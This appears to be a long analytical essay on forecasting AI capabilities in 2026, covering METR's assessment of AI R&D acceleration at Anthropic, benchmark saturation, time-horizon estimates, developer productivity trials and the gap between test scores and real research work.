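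METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors contributed to its start in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help competitors. METR adds that even people who saw the removed evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

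METR seems somewhat independent. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it gets free use of the models. They also report that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company about to do so has little reason to hide rapid progress, so it's unlikely that the evidence is missing because it was impressive. The evidence may still have been less conclusive than the summary suggests.

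Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a rough calculation that bears on whether a doubling is plausible. He started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than human-written code that does the same thing.

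The other calculation comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. She treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods using it. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to grow two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output depends on the square root of each, so researchers' effective labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

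Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and her figure depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labor mattered much more than experiments, a far smaller boost would be enough.

Cotra also argues that the speed-up could compound, which would mean growth faster than exponential. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Cotra's own reasoning also gives reason for caution. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more each year just to hold progress at the new pace, and even more to raise it again. One year of data can't show whether Anthropic's progress has moved to a steeper straight line or started on a curve that will keep getting steeper.

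### One jump or a faster pace?

Critics of METR's estimate point to Claude Mythos, which is a larger type of model than Anthropic's earlier Opus series and scored well above the existing trend. A single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after, would also show a lot of progress in one year, but it leads to a very different forecast.

The trend on Anthropic's index since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, and METR's ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before that. The next year should bring another 29 points if the whole change is a faster pace, or 15 if about half of the past year's gain came from one jump. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI.

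Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a jump but no change in pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they keep rising steeply after Mythos. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to take the scores on trust.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and favors a mixture. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay also suggests that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise, and that companies may have hired more researchers. Two of the 11 employees whom METR quoted named hiring as a major cause.

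New releases can show which explanation is right, though slowly. If there was only a jump, models of the same size should go back to improving at the old pace. If AI is speeding up research, the faster pace should continue across several model sizes and appear at other companies whose staff rely on similar tools. Until the answer is clear, a forecaster can give weight to both forecasts instead of choosing the line that looks better.

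### Predicting scores from training compute

All the curves so far predict scores from the date. The main alternative is to predict them from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. As developers increase compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall very regularly. If benchmark scores rose as regularly with compute, a company could train a few small models and work out how well a much larger one would score.

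OpenAI tried this before it trained GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict results on part of HumanEval, the test of short Python exercises. The formula was roughly:

−ln(pass rate) = *a* · *C*^(−*k*)

*C* is compute, and *a* and *k* are estimated from the small models' results. Suppose the left side falls from 2 to 1 when compute rises tenfold. The pass rate then rises from 14% to 37%. Another tenfold increase in compute should halve the left side again, bringing the pass rate to 61%. OpenAI's predictions were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of exercises.

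Later studies found the method much less dependable for particular tasks. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, predicted scores for models with ten times the compute of those used to fit the curve. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large group of tasks, but 18 points for single tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

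A benchmark score can stay near zero and then climb steeply even when a model's skill at each step of a problem improves smoothly. If a problem has ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves only 3% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. An average over many tasks hides these steep climbs because scores on different tasks start to rise at different times.

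Forecasters outside the companies often don't know how much compute a model used, because companies often don't publish it, and a given amount produces more capability every year as methods improve. Compute also goes into reinforcement learning and long reasoning at test time, so the size of a training run no longer describes a model well. According to Lorica, METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. A forecast from compute alone would therefore have missed it. To predict a 2027 score from compute, a forecaster would need to estimate both how much compute companies will use and how quickly their methods will improve, and METR and its critics disagree about the second.

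## Forecasting when the best models reach the top of a test

A curve of benchmark scores can describe progress only while the benchmark still separates the best models. FrontierMath stopped separating them within two years of its release, and METR's software tasks stopped within months of their revision in January 2026. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when a test will reach that point and decide how to treat the last scores before it.

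### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if nobody can reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are close to the highest level that seems possible. To check whether the models differ, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the gap that chance could produce on a test of *n* questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{\sqrt{n}}}\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s_1)^2+\mathrm{SE}(s_5)^2}}\qquad \text{index}=e^{-R^2}$$

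If all five models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

The index divides the variance by the square root of *n*, the number of questions, whereas the usual standard error divides it by *n*. It uses the square root because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the usual formula would make tiny gaps on the largest tests look important. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 91%. The index is then 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error it would be 0.007, which is in the lowest of the five categories. When the usual standard error was used for all the benchmarks, their ranking stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is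 therefore better for comparing tests than for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

Checking whether scores are near the ceiling is harder, because the ceiling is usually unknown. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, so a high index can also mean that models have stalled at a level they will later pass. This happened with SWE-bench Verified. In March 2026 its top four scores were all about 80%, for which the formula gives an index of 0.99, but Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% three months later, perhaps partly because it had memorized some answers.

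### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, which they found in AI companies' reports and highly cited papers. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, and very high in 14. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The sample may understate how quickly benchmarks saturate. A benchmark taken from company reports had to appear in at least five of them, and companies may stop reporting one that saturates at once.

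| Feature of the benchmark | Link with saturation |
|---|---|
| Age | Older tests are more saturated |
| Number of questions | Larger tests are less saturated |
| Questions chosen or written by experts | Less saturated at similar ages |
| Many citations | More saturated, but age explains most of it |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but these tests are 16 months younger on average |
| Private questions | No clear difference |
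| Open-ended answers | No clear difference |
| Questions made from templates | No clear difference |

A test's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the features together. Part of the effect of size comes from the index's formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. The same scores that give an index of 0.78 on 100 questions give about 0.08 on 10,000. Size is still useful to a forecaster because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

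The result for private questions is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated tests among those four would fall from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Still, privacy plausibly makes little difference. Private questions prevent some kinds of cheating, but they don't stop models from getting better at the subject, and models saturated FrontierMath even though nearly all of its problems were private.

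### How a ceiling distorts the trend

In an invented example of how scores change near the top of a test, the ceiling is 95% and the best model's ability, measured in log-odds, rises by one unit every six months.

| Month | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | – |
| 6 | 69% | 22 |
| 12 | 84% | 14 |
| 18 | 90% | 7 |
| 24 | 93% | 3 |
| 30 | 94% | 1 |

By month 30 the scores have almost stopped rising, although the models improved as much in the last six months as in the first six. A speed-up would be just as hard to see. If the pace doubled after month 18, the score at month 24 would be 94% instead of 93%, a difference of one question on a 100-question test.

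Similarly, the record on SWE-bench Verified did not rise from November 2025 to March 2026, while METR's estimate of the longest time horizon more than doubled, from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

Converting the scores to log-odds removes the flattening near 100% but magnifies the noise there. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99.6%, which is 3.5 units wide in log-odds. A model that solved 20 of the tier's 41 private problems would have an interval only 1.2 units wide. The log-odds scores of the newest and strongest models, which matter most to a forecast, are therefore the least certain.

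A perfect score shows only that a model has at least a certain ability. Statisticians call such data censored, and they usually record the point as "at least this much" and fit the curve accordingly. Suppose a set of tasks can't measure time horizons above 16 hours, and a new model solves nearly all of them. If a forecaster records the result as 16 hours, a trend that predicted 80 hours will look badly wrong, even though 80 is consistent with "at least 16". Dropping the point would also be a mistake, because the result is evidence against any trend that predicted five hours.

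Uncertainty about faulty problems also affects forecasts of when models will reach the top of a test. On FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, a straight line in log-odds through the record scores of November 2024 and December 2025 reaches 90% in October 2026. If the forecaster first corrects both scores for the faulty problems, the line reaches 90% in April 2026. The record on the repaired test was 87% in June 2026, so the corrected forecast was a little early. But at the end of 2025 nobody knew how many problems were faulty, and correcting for them moves the forecast by six months.

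### METR's tasks run out

METR's software tasks reached their limit in the first half of 2026, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 show how this affects measurement. On 20 February METR put the model's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it removed a mistaken penalty on steep curves from its calculation, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. METR then analyzed the same results in other reasonable ways. The last four rows of the table each show the estimate after one or two changes to the 12-hour analysis.

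| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate | 14 h 30 min |
| Penalty removed | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Of the versions METR tried, the one that gave all models the same slope, instead of a separate slope for each, best predicted results on left-out groups of tasks. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figure in that row.

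To correct for errors in the human times, METR added random errors to them, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no errors. This method is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%.

The estimate is lower on private tasks almost entirely because they leave out a handful of public ones. Four of these are long machine-learning problems from a collection called RE-Bench, in which the aim is to make something work better or faster. Opus 4.5 solved these four 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 solved them 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR suspects that the drop occurs because very few tasks are hard enough to affect the estimate. If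 so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, but a slightly different choice of tasks would have produced a figure of seven hours.

Nearly all the alternatives lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high for the work that METR's tasks represent. The error matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, the whole range from 14.5 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes covers about five months of progress. The 95% interval after the correction, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 13 months. Most of that interval's width comes from METR's limited choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that also allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%.

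The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do all but a few of the tasks. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so there was no evidence about how the model would do on a two-week job. The upper end of the estimate depended on the assumed shape of the curve.

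In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also warns that its list was never a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer, the list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the Mythos estimate was the last point on the chart. Anyone extending the trend in September therefore had no estimate newer than May's, and that estimate was best read as a lower bound.

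### Building a harder test

A new test makes scores useful again, but they can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. The first few scores can also mislead, because designers usually look for tasks that current models fail. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 200 candidate tasks. The designer runs it once and keeps the 140 tasks it fails, so its score on the finished test is 0%. On a second run, the same model will solve about 42 of them and score 30%. This looks like rapid progress on a chart, though the model hasn't changed. A different model of equal ability would also score 30%, and would seem far better than the one the designer used. Designers can avoid both problems by running every model afresh on the finished test, including the one they used to choose the tasks.

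Building the tasks also takes time. If it takes six months and the designers want the test to last for a year after that, horizons will double five times in those 18 months, at one doubling every 3.6 months. The longest tasks therefore have to be 32 times as long as the current horizon. If that horizon is 12 hours, they have to be 384 hours long, or almost ten working weeks. Tasks only four times as long as the current horizon would become too short about five weeks after release.

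Long tasks are also expensive to time. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, having two experts each complete fifty 32-hour tasks costs $160,000 to $320,000, excluding bonuses and failed attempts. For 384-hour tasks, the cost is $1.9 million to $3.8 million, and each expert needs ten weeks for a single task. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones.

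Cotra also warns that the time horizon could stop being a useful scale even with an unlimited budget, because there may be few tasks that truly take one person several months. A project that long usually splits into pieces that different people can do, whereas an hour's work on a single bug doesn't. She compares large software projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred very short tasks. METR excludes work of this kind, and counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the time a whole team would need instead.

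Joining the new series to the old one requires models that have been run on both tests. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

The overlap matters because the revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, and METR's first estimate for it, on the revised tasks, was 870 minutes. Comparing that estimate with GPT-5's old figure would suggest that horizons were doubling every 2.3 months, while comparing it with the revised figure gives 3.0 months. Over a year, the faster rate multiplies the horizon by 40 and the slower one by 17.

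One model scored on both the old scale and the new one isn't enough to convert between them, because the revision raised some models' horizons and lowered others'. A forecaster needs several models with mid-range scores on both tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős conjectures, so its scores barely help link those two tests.

### The longer suite of November 2026

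On 20 November, METR published results on a new and longer set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete has kept doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR's original tasks gave the same doubling time for models released since 2024. The working week also fits the earlier estimates reasonably well. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February doubled every 3.6 months, a model released in September, as GPT-6 Astra was, would reach 46 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach 24 hours. The faster trend came closer, if a working week is 40 hours.

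This is decent evidence that progress on such tasks continued while METR's chart could not show it, but it isn't a precise test. Starting from the private-task estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes, the faster trend predicts only 28 hours. The tasks are also different, and January's much smaller revision changed some models' horizons by half. According to Newsroom America, the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. If METR relied on estimates instead of timed attempts for many of them, the new horizons could be very inaccurate, because one in five of its earlier estimates was wrong by more than a factor of four.

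The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons, provided that the errors are similar for short and long tasks. A forecaster can reasonably keep 3.6 months as the central estimate for well-specified software work and put a wide margin of error around the starting point.

### Are benchmarks running out?

Some researchers who evaluate AI models think benchmarks can no longer show what the best models cannot do. AI companies' safety policies depend partly on such evidence, because a company can argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous by pointing to tasks it fails. Once a model reaches the top of a test, the test has no such tasks left. Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had been using to rule out one of its higher risk levels, so the company instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They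 said no, but outsiders have good reason to trust the researchers' judgment less than a test result.

Doubts about METR's chart had spread by the spring. Cotra wrote in March that her colleagues at METR might struggle to create similar tasks that could measure AI agents through the end of the year. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

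Epoch AI's benchmark builders are more optimistic. They argue that a saturated test is still informative because it establishes that models can do that kind of task. They also argue that people can build harder tests, and events in the rest of 2026 mostly support this second claim. METR produced a longer set of tasks before the end of the year. Epoch AI released its Erdős benchmark in the same month that Astra saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier, and no model has come close to saturating the new benchmark. Developers can also extend MirrorCode by adding larger programs.

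But a harder test doesn't necessarily show the upper limit of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many Erdős conjectures when it had a larger budget and repeated attempts. In November, two months after that benchmark's release, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A low score shows only what a model can't do at the budget tested. To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator would have to spend as much as a determined user might, which makes the test even slower and more expensive. Kinniment and colleagues, who built METR's new tasks, warn in the title of their report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

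The case for estimating the most a model could do is therefore weaker than the case for forecasting. Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing that limit. They only need to know how results under fixed conditions change from one model to the next, and new tests can keep measuring this change if they overlap with the old ones.

Old tests can also be used to measure other kinds of progress after the best scores stop moving. The cost of reaching a given score still falls, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Reliability also still has room to improve. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a length for which METR had plenty of tasks. If that horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will not reach 16 hours until the spring of 2027, almost a year after the 50% horizon became unreliable. Fitting a curve of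 a different shape can double the 80% figure, but a forecaster who uses the same curve for every model can still follow the trend.

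## From test scores to real software and research work

Longer and harder tests can extend a trend line, but most people who use a forecast care about work outside the test. A manager wants to know how many of next year's bugs a model will fix, and a research director how many experiments it can run. Benchmark tasks differ from such work mostly in ways that make them easier for AI. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can usually score the result. At work, a request may be half a sentence long, the background may be in a colleague's head, and someone has to decide whether the job is worth doing.

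Benchmarks built from real jobs also leave out much of the communication those jobs involve. People wrote the problem reports and tests behind SWE-bench for one another, often during long exchanges between project maintainers and contributors, as OpenAI notes in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark keeps one report and one set of tests from each exchange, so a model can't get clarification from the reporter or feedback on its first draft.

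### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project, and they consider more than whether the tests pass. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes written by AI, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The 296 changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they shouldn't reject a change for lacking tests of its own.

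Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of less than three points.

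Some changes were rejected for their style or for not following the project's own conventions. Others passed every test but didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code. Claude Opus 4 got barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality, which Sonnet 4.5 then improved.

The discount would probably be smaller for a team that sends work back for revision. The models had one attempt each, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which would make the AI changes look worse by comparison. On the other hand, the human changes averaged only 17 lines, and reviewers have more to object to in a larger change.

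The most important question for a forecast is whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates grows over time. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When only record-setting models were included, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence that acceptance rates are improving more slowly.

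Even the larger difference is about what we would see if the acceptance rate had stayed a constant proportion of the test score. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks on average, and the corrected acceptance rate was about 32%, or 57% of the test score. The test score rose by roughly 28 points a year. At a constant 57%, the acceptance rate would have risen by 16 points a year, or 12 fewer, and METR measured a slightly smaller difference than that. So in this study, doubling the test score roughly doubled the number of usable changes.

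### Developers with and without AI

Most programmers work alongside a model, so a forecaster also needs to know how much it speeds up their work. METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most an hour or two long, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

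AI slowed these developers down, even though the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The developers knew their projects well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the same data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

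METR considers its own figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation too.

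Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. Timing was also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an agent (a model that carries out a task with tools) was running.

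Other methods tend to overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff finished their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI. The researcher who made the estimate calls it a soft upper bound on their real gain. People choose tasks that suit the tool, and they do some tasks only because the tool makes them quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but might never have built it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked.

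The tasks that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain. If AI makes half of a week's work ten times faster, the whole week's work still takes 55% as long as before. Output therefore rises by a factor of about 1.8, although measuring only the AI-assisted tasks would show a tenfold speedup.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Company records cover much more real work than any trial. OpenAI tracks what happens when its researchers give tasks to coding agents, and it sorts the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

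| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A team that mostly does one of these kinds of work would learn little from the average success rate.

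The mix of tasks also makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. If the agents never improved but monitoring grew from 40% to 60% of the work, with the rest being code for running models, overall success would rise from 47% to 57% at the rates above. A change in the mix could explain the whole rise from 23% to 46% only if researchers had delegated almost no monitoring in March, so better agents probably account for much of it.

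Changes in delegation can also hide progress. Suppose an agent's success rate on familiar tasks rises from 40% to 60%, and researchers respond by filling half of its queue with harder tasks, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall success rate stays at 40%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that researchers were delegating more monitoring and also more long and high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length solves only part of the problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

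An AI classifier judged the outcomes in the September analysis, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such tasks are probably common in the work that is hardest to check, so the true success rate for that work could be quite different. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so a forecaster shouldn't combine the two sets of figures.

The unaided success rate also doesn't measure how useful an agent is. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. If a task would take a person three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, using it saves 83 minutes on average, or about an hour after 20 minutes of checking the result.

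OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. But the researchers didn't have to make that trade, and they don't pay for the tokens themselves. High-level planning was also still a tiny share of the agents' output in September, so the researchers were still deciding what to work on.

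### A thirtyfold gap in time horizons

Ramez Naam thinks such records show that the best-known forecasts are far too optimistic. He converted ECI values into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimated that the best model from any company had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

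He attributes this to benchmark builders favoring tasks that a machine can mark, which leaves out most of the messiness of real work. He doesn't accuse METR or other forecasters of carelessness, since they had no workplace data when they started. In an addendum, he considers three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible.

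The first objection is partly right, because Naam compares workplace data with a time horizon converted from ECI scores rather than a measured one. METR's own results put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 70 minutes for an 80% success rate in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, the best model at the start of September would reach about 4.4 hours, a sixth of Naam's 26.7. That is still 22 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so a large gap remains even without the ECI.

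Anthropic's lead could explain why the ratio is so much higher for the best model than for OpenAI's own models. It can't explain the figure of 33, which compares only OpenAI's models. Claude may still do better on real work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible.

Impossible tasks are a much more serious problem for the comparison. A benchmark builder can check that each task has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or test an idea that can't work. Nobody outside the companies knows what percentage of delegated tasks are impossible. If it is 15%, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as the one METR fitted to GPT-5, that alone makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. At 19%, the horizon is 40 times shorter,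 and above 20%, the agent can't reach 80% overall however short the tasks are.

A 50% success rate gives a sturdier comparison. METR's curve also fits OpenAI's two time bands, if tasks in them take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each band):

| Implied internal horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
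| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon for October, 16 minutes, is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had completed 37% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been less than ten minutes, while the 50% horizon would have barely changed.

On METR's newest tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about a working week. That is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes for tasks delegated at OpenAI, though some researchers there may have been using weaker models. If 19% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon on the rest would be roughly twice as long, and the gap would still be about ninefold. Impossible tasks could therefore explain all of Naam's 33-fold gap at an 80% success rate, but only part of the gap at 50%.

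The two horizons may also be based on different measures of human time. METR's experts generally start with the same instructions as the model, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code and the people who wrote it. A job that takes this researcher 20 minutes could take an outsider several hours. If OpenAI's estimates are based on the insider's time and METR's on the outsider's, the same agent will seem to have a much shorter horizon at OpenAI. Still, a company planning its own work needs the insider's time, so Naam is right that METR's hours are too generous for that purpose.

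### Work that depends on judgment

Agents do worst on tasks where success is hard to define. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to follow, because a good choice may take months to show results and nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

METR's judgment tasks from November 2026 fit this pattern. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, quoting *MIT Technology Review*, reports that computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed such tasks, was not surprised by the results, and thought much more work was needed. More work does seem necessary, because the result for evaluation design depends on one small group's idea of what is useful, and finding no useful evaluations doesn't show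 how close the models came.

For *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had strong views, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred from each pair. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree with 77% of the answers, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%.

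The model's score of 60% on 92 pairs has a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%, and guessing would give 50%. It also scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so a forecaster couldn't have used that score to predict, even roughly, how well it would judge research. The pairs were also the clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only those with high agreement. The answer key reflects people's taste, though, and the researchers don't know which proposals would have worked.

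### Signs of rapid transfer

Scores on realistic work can start low and still rise fast. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

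Scores on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 also took 13 months to rise from under 2% to about 40%, between November 2024 and December 2025. So once the index existed, agents improved at paid freelance work about as fast as they had at closed mathematics problems roughly a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the view that progress on tests brings little progress on real work.

However, Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so half of the latest score depends on a single model run at high effort. Freelance projects are also the part of a company's work that is easiest to hand to a stranger. The client has already decided what to buy and written it down, which removes much of the need for the context and judgment that agents struggle with elsewhere.

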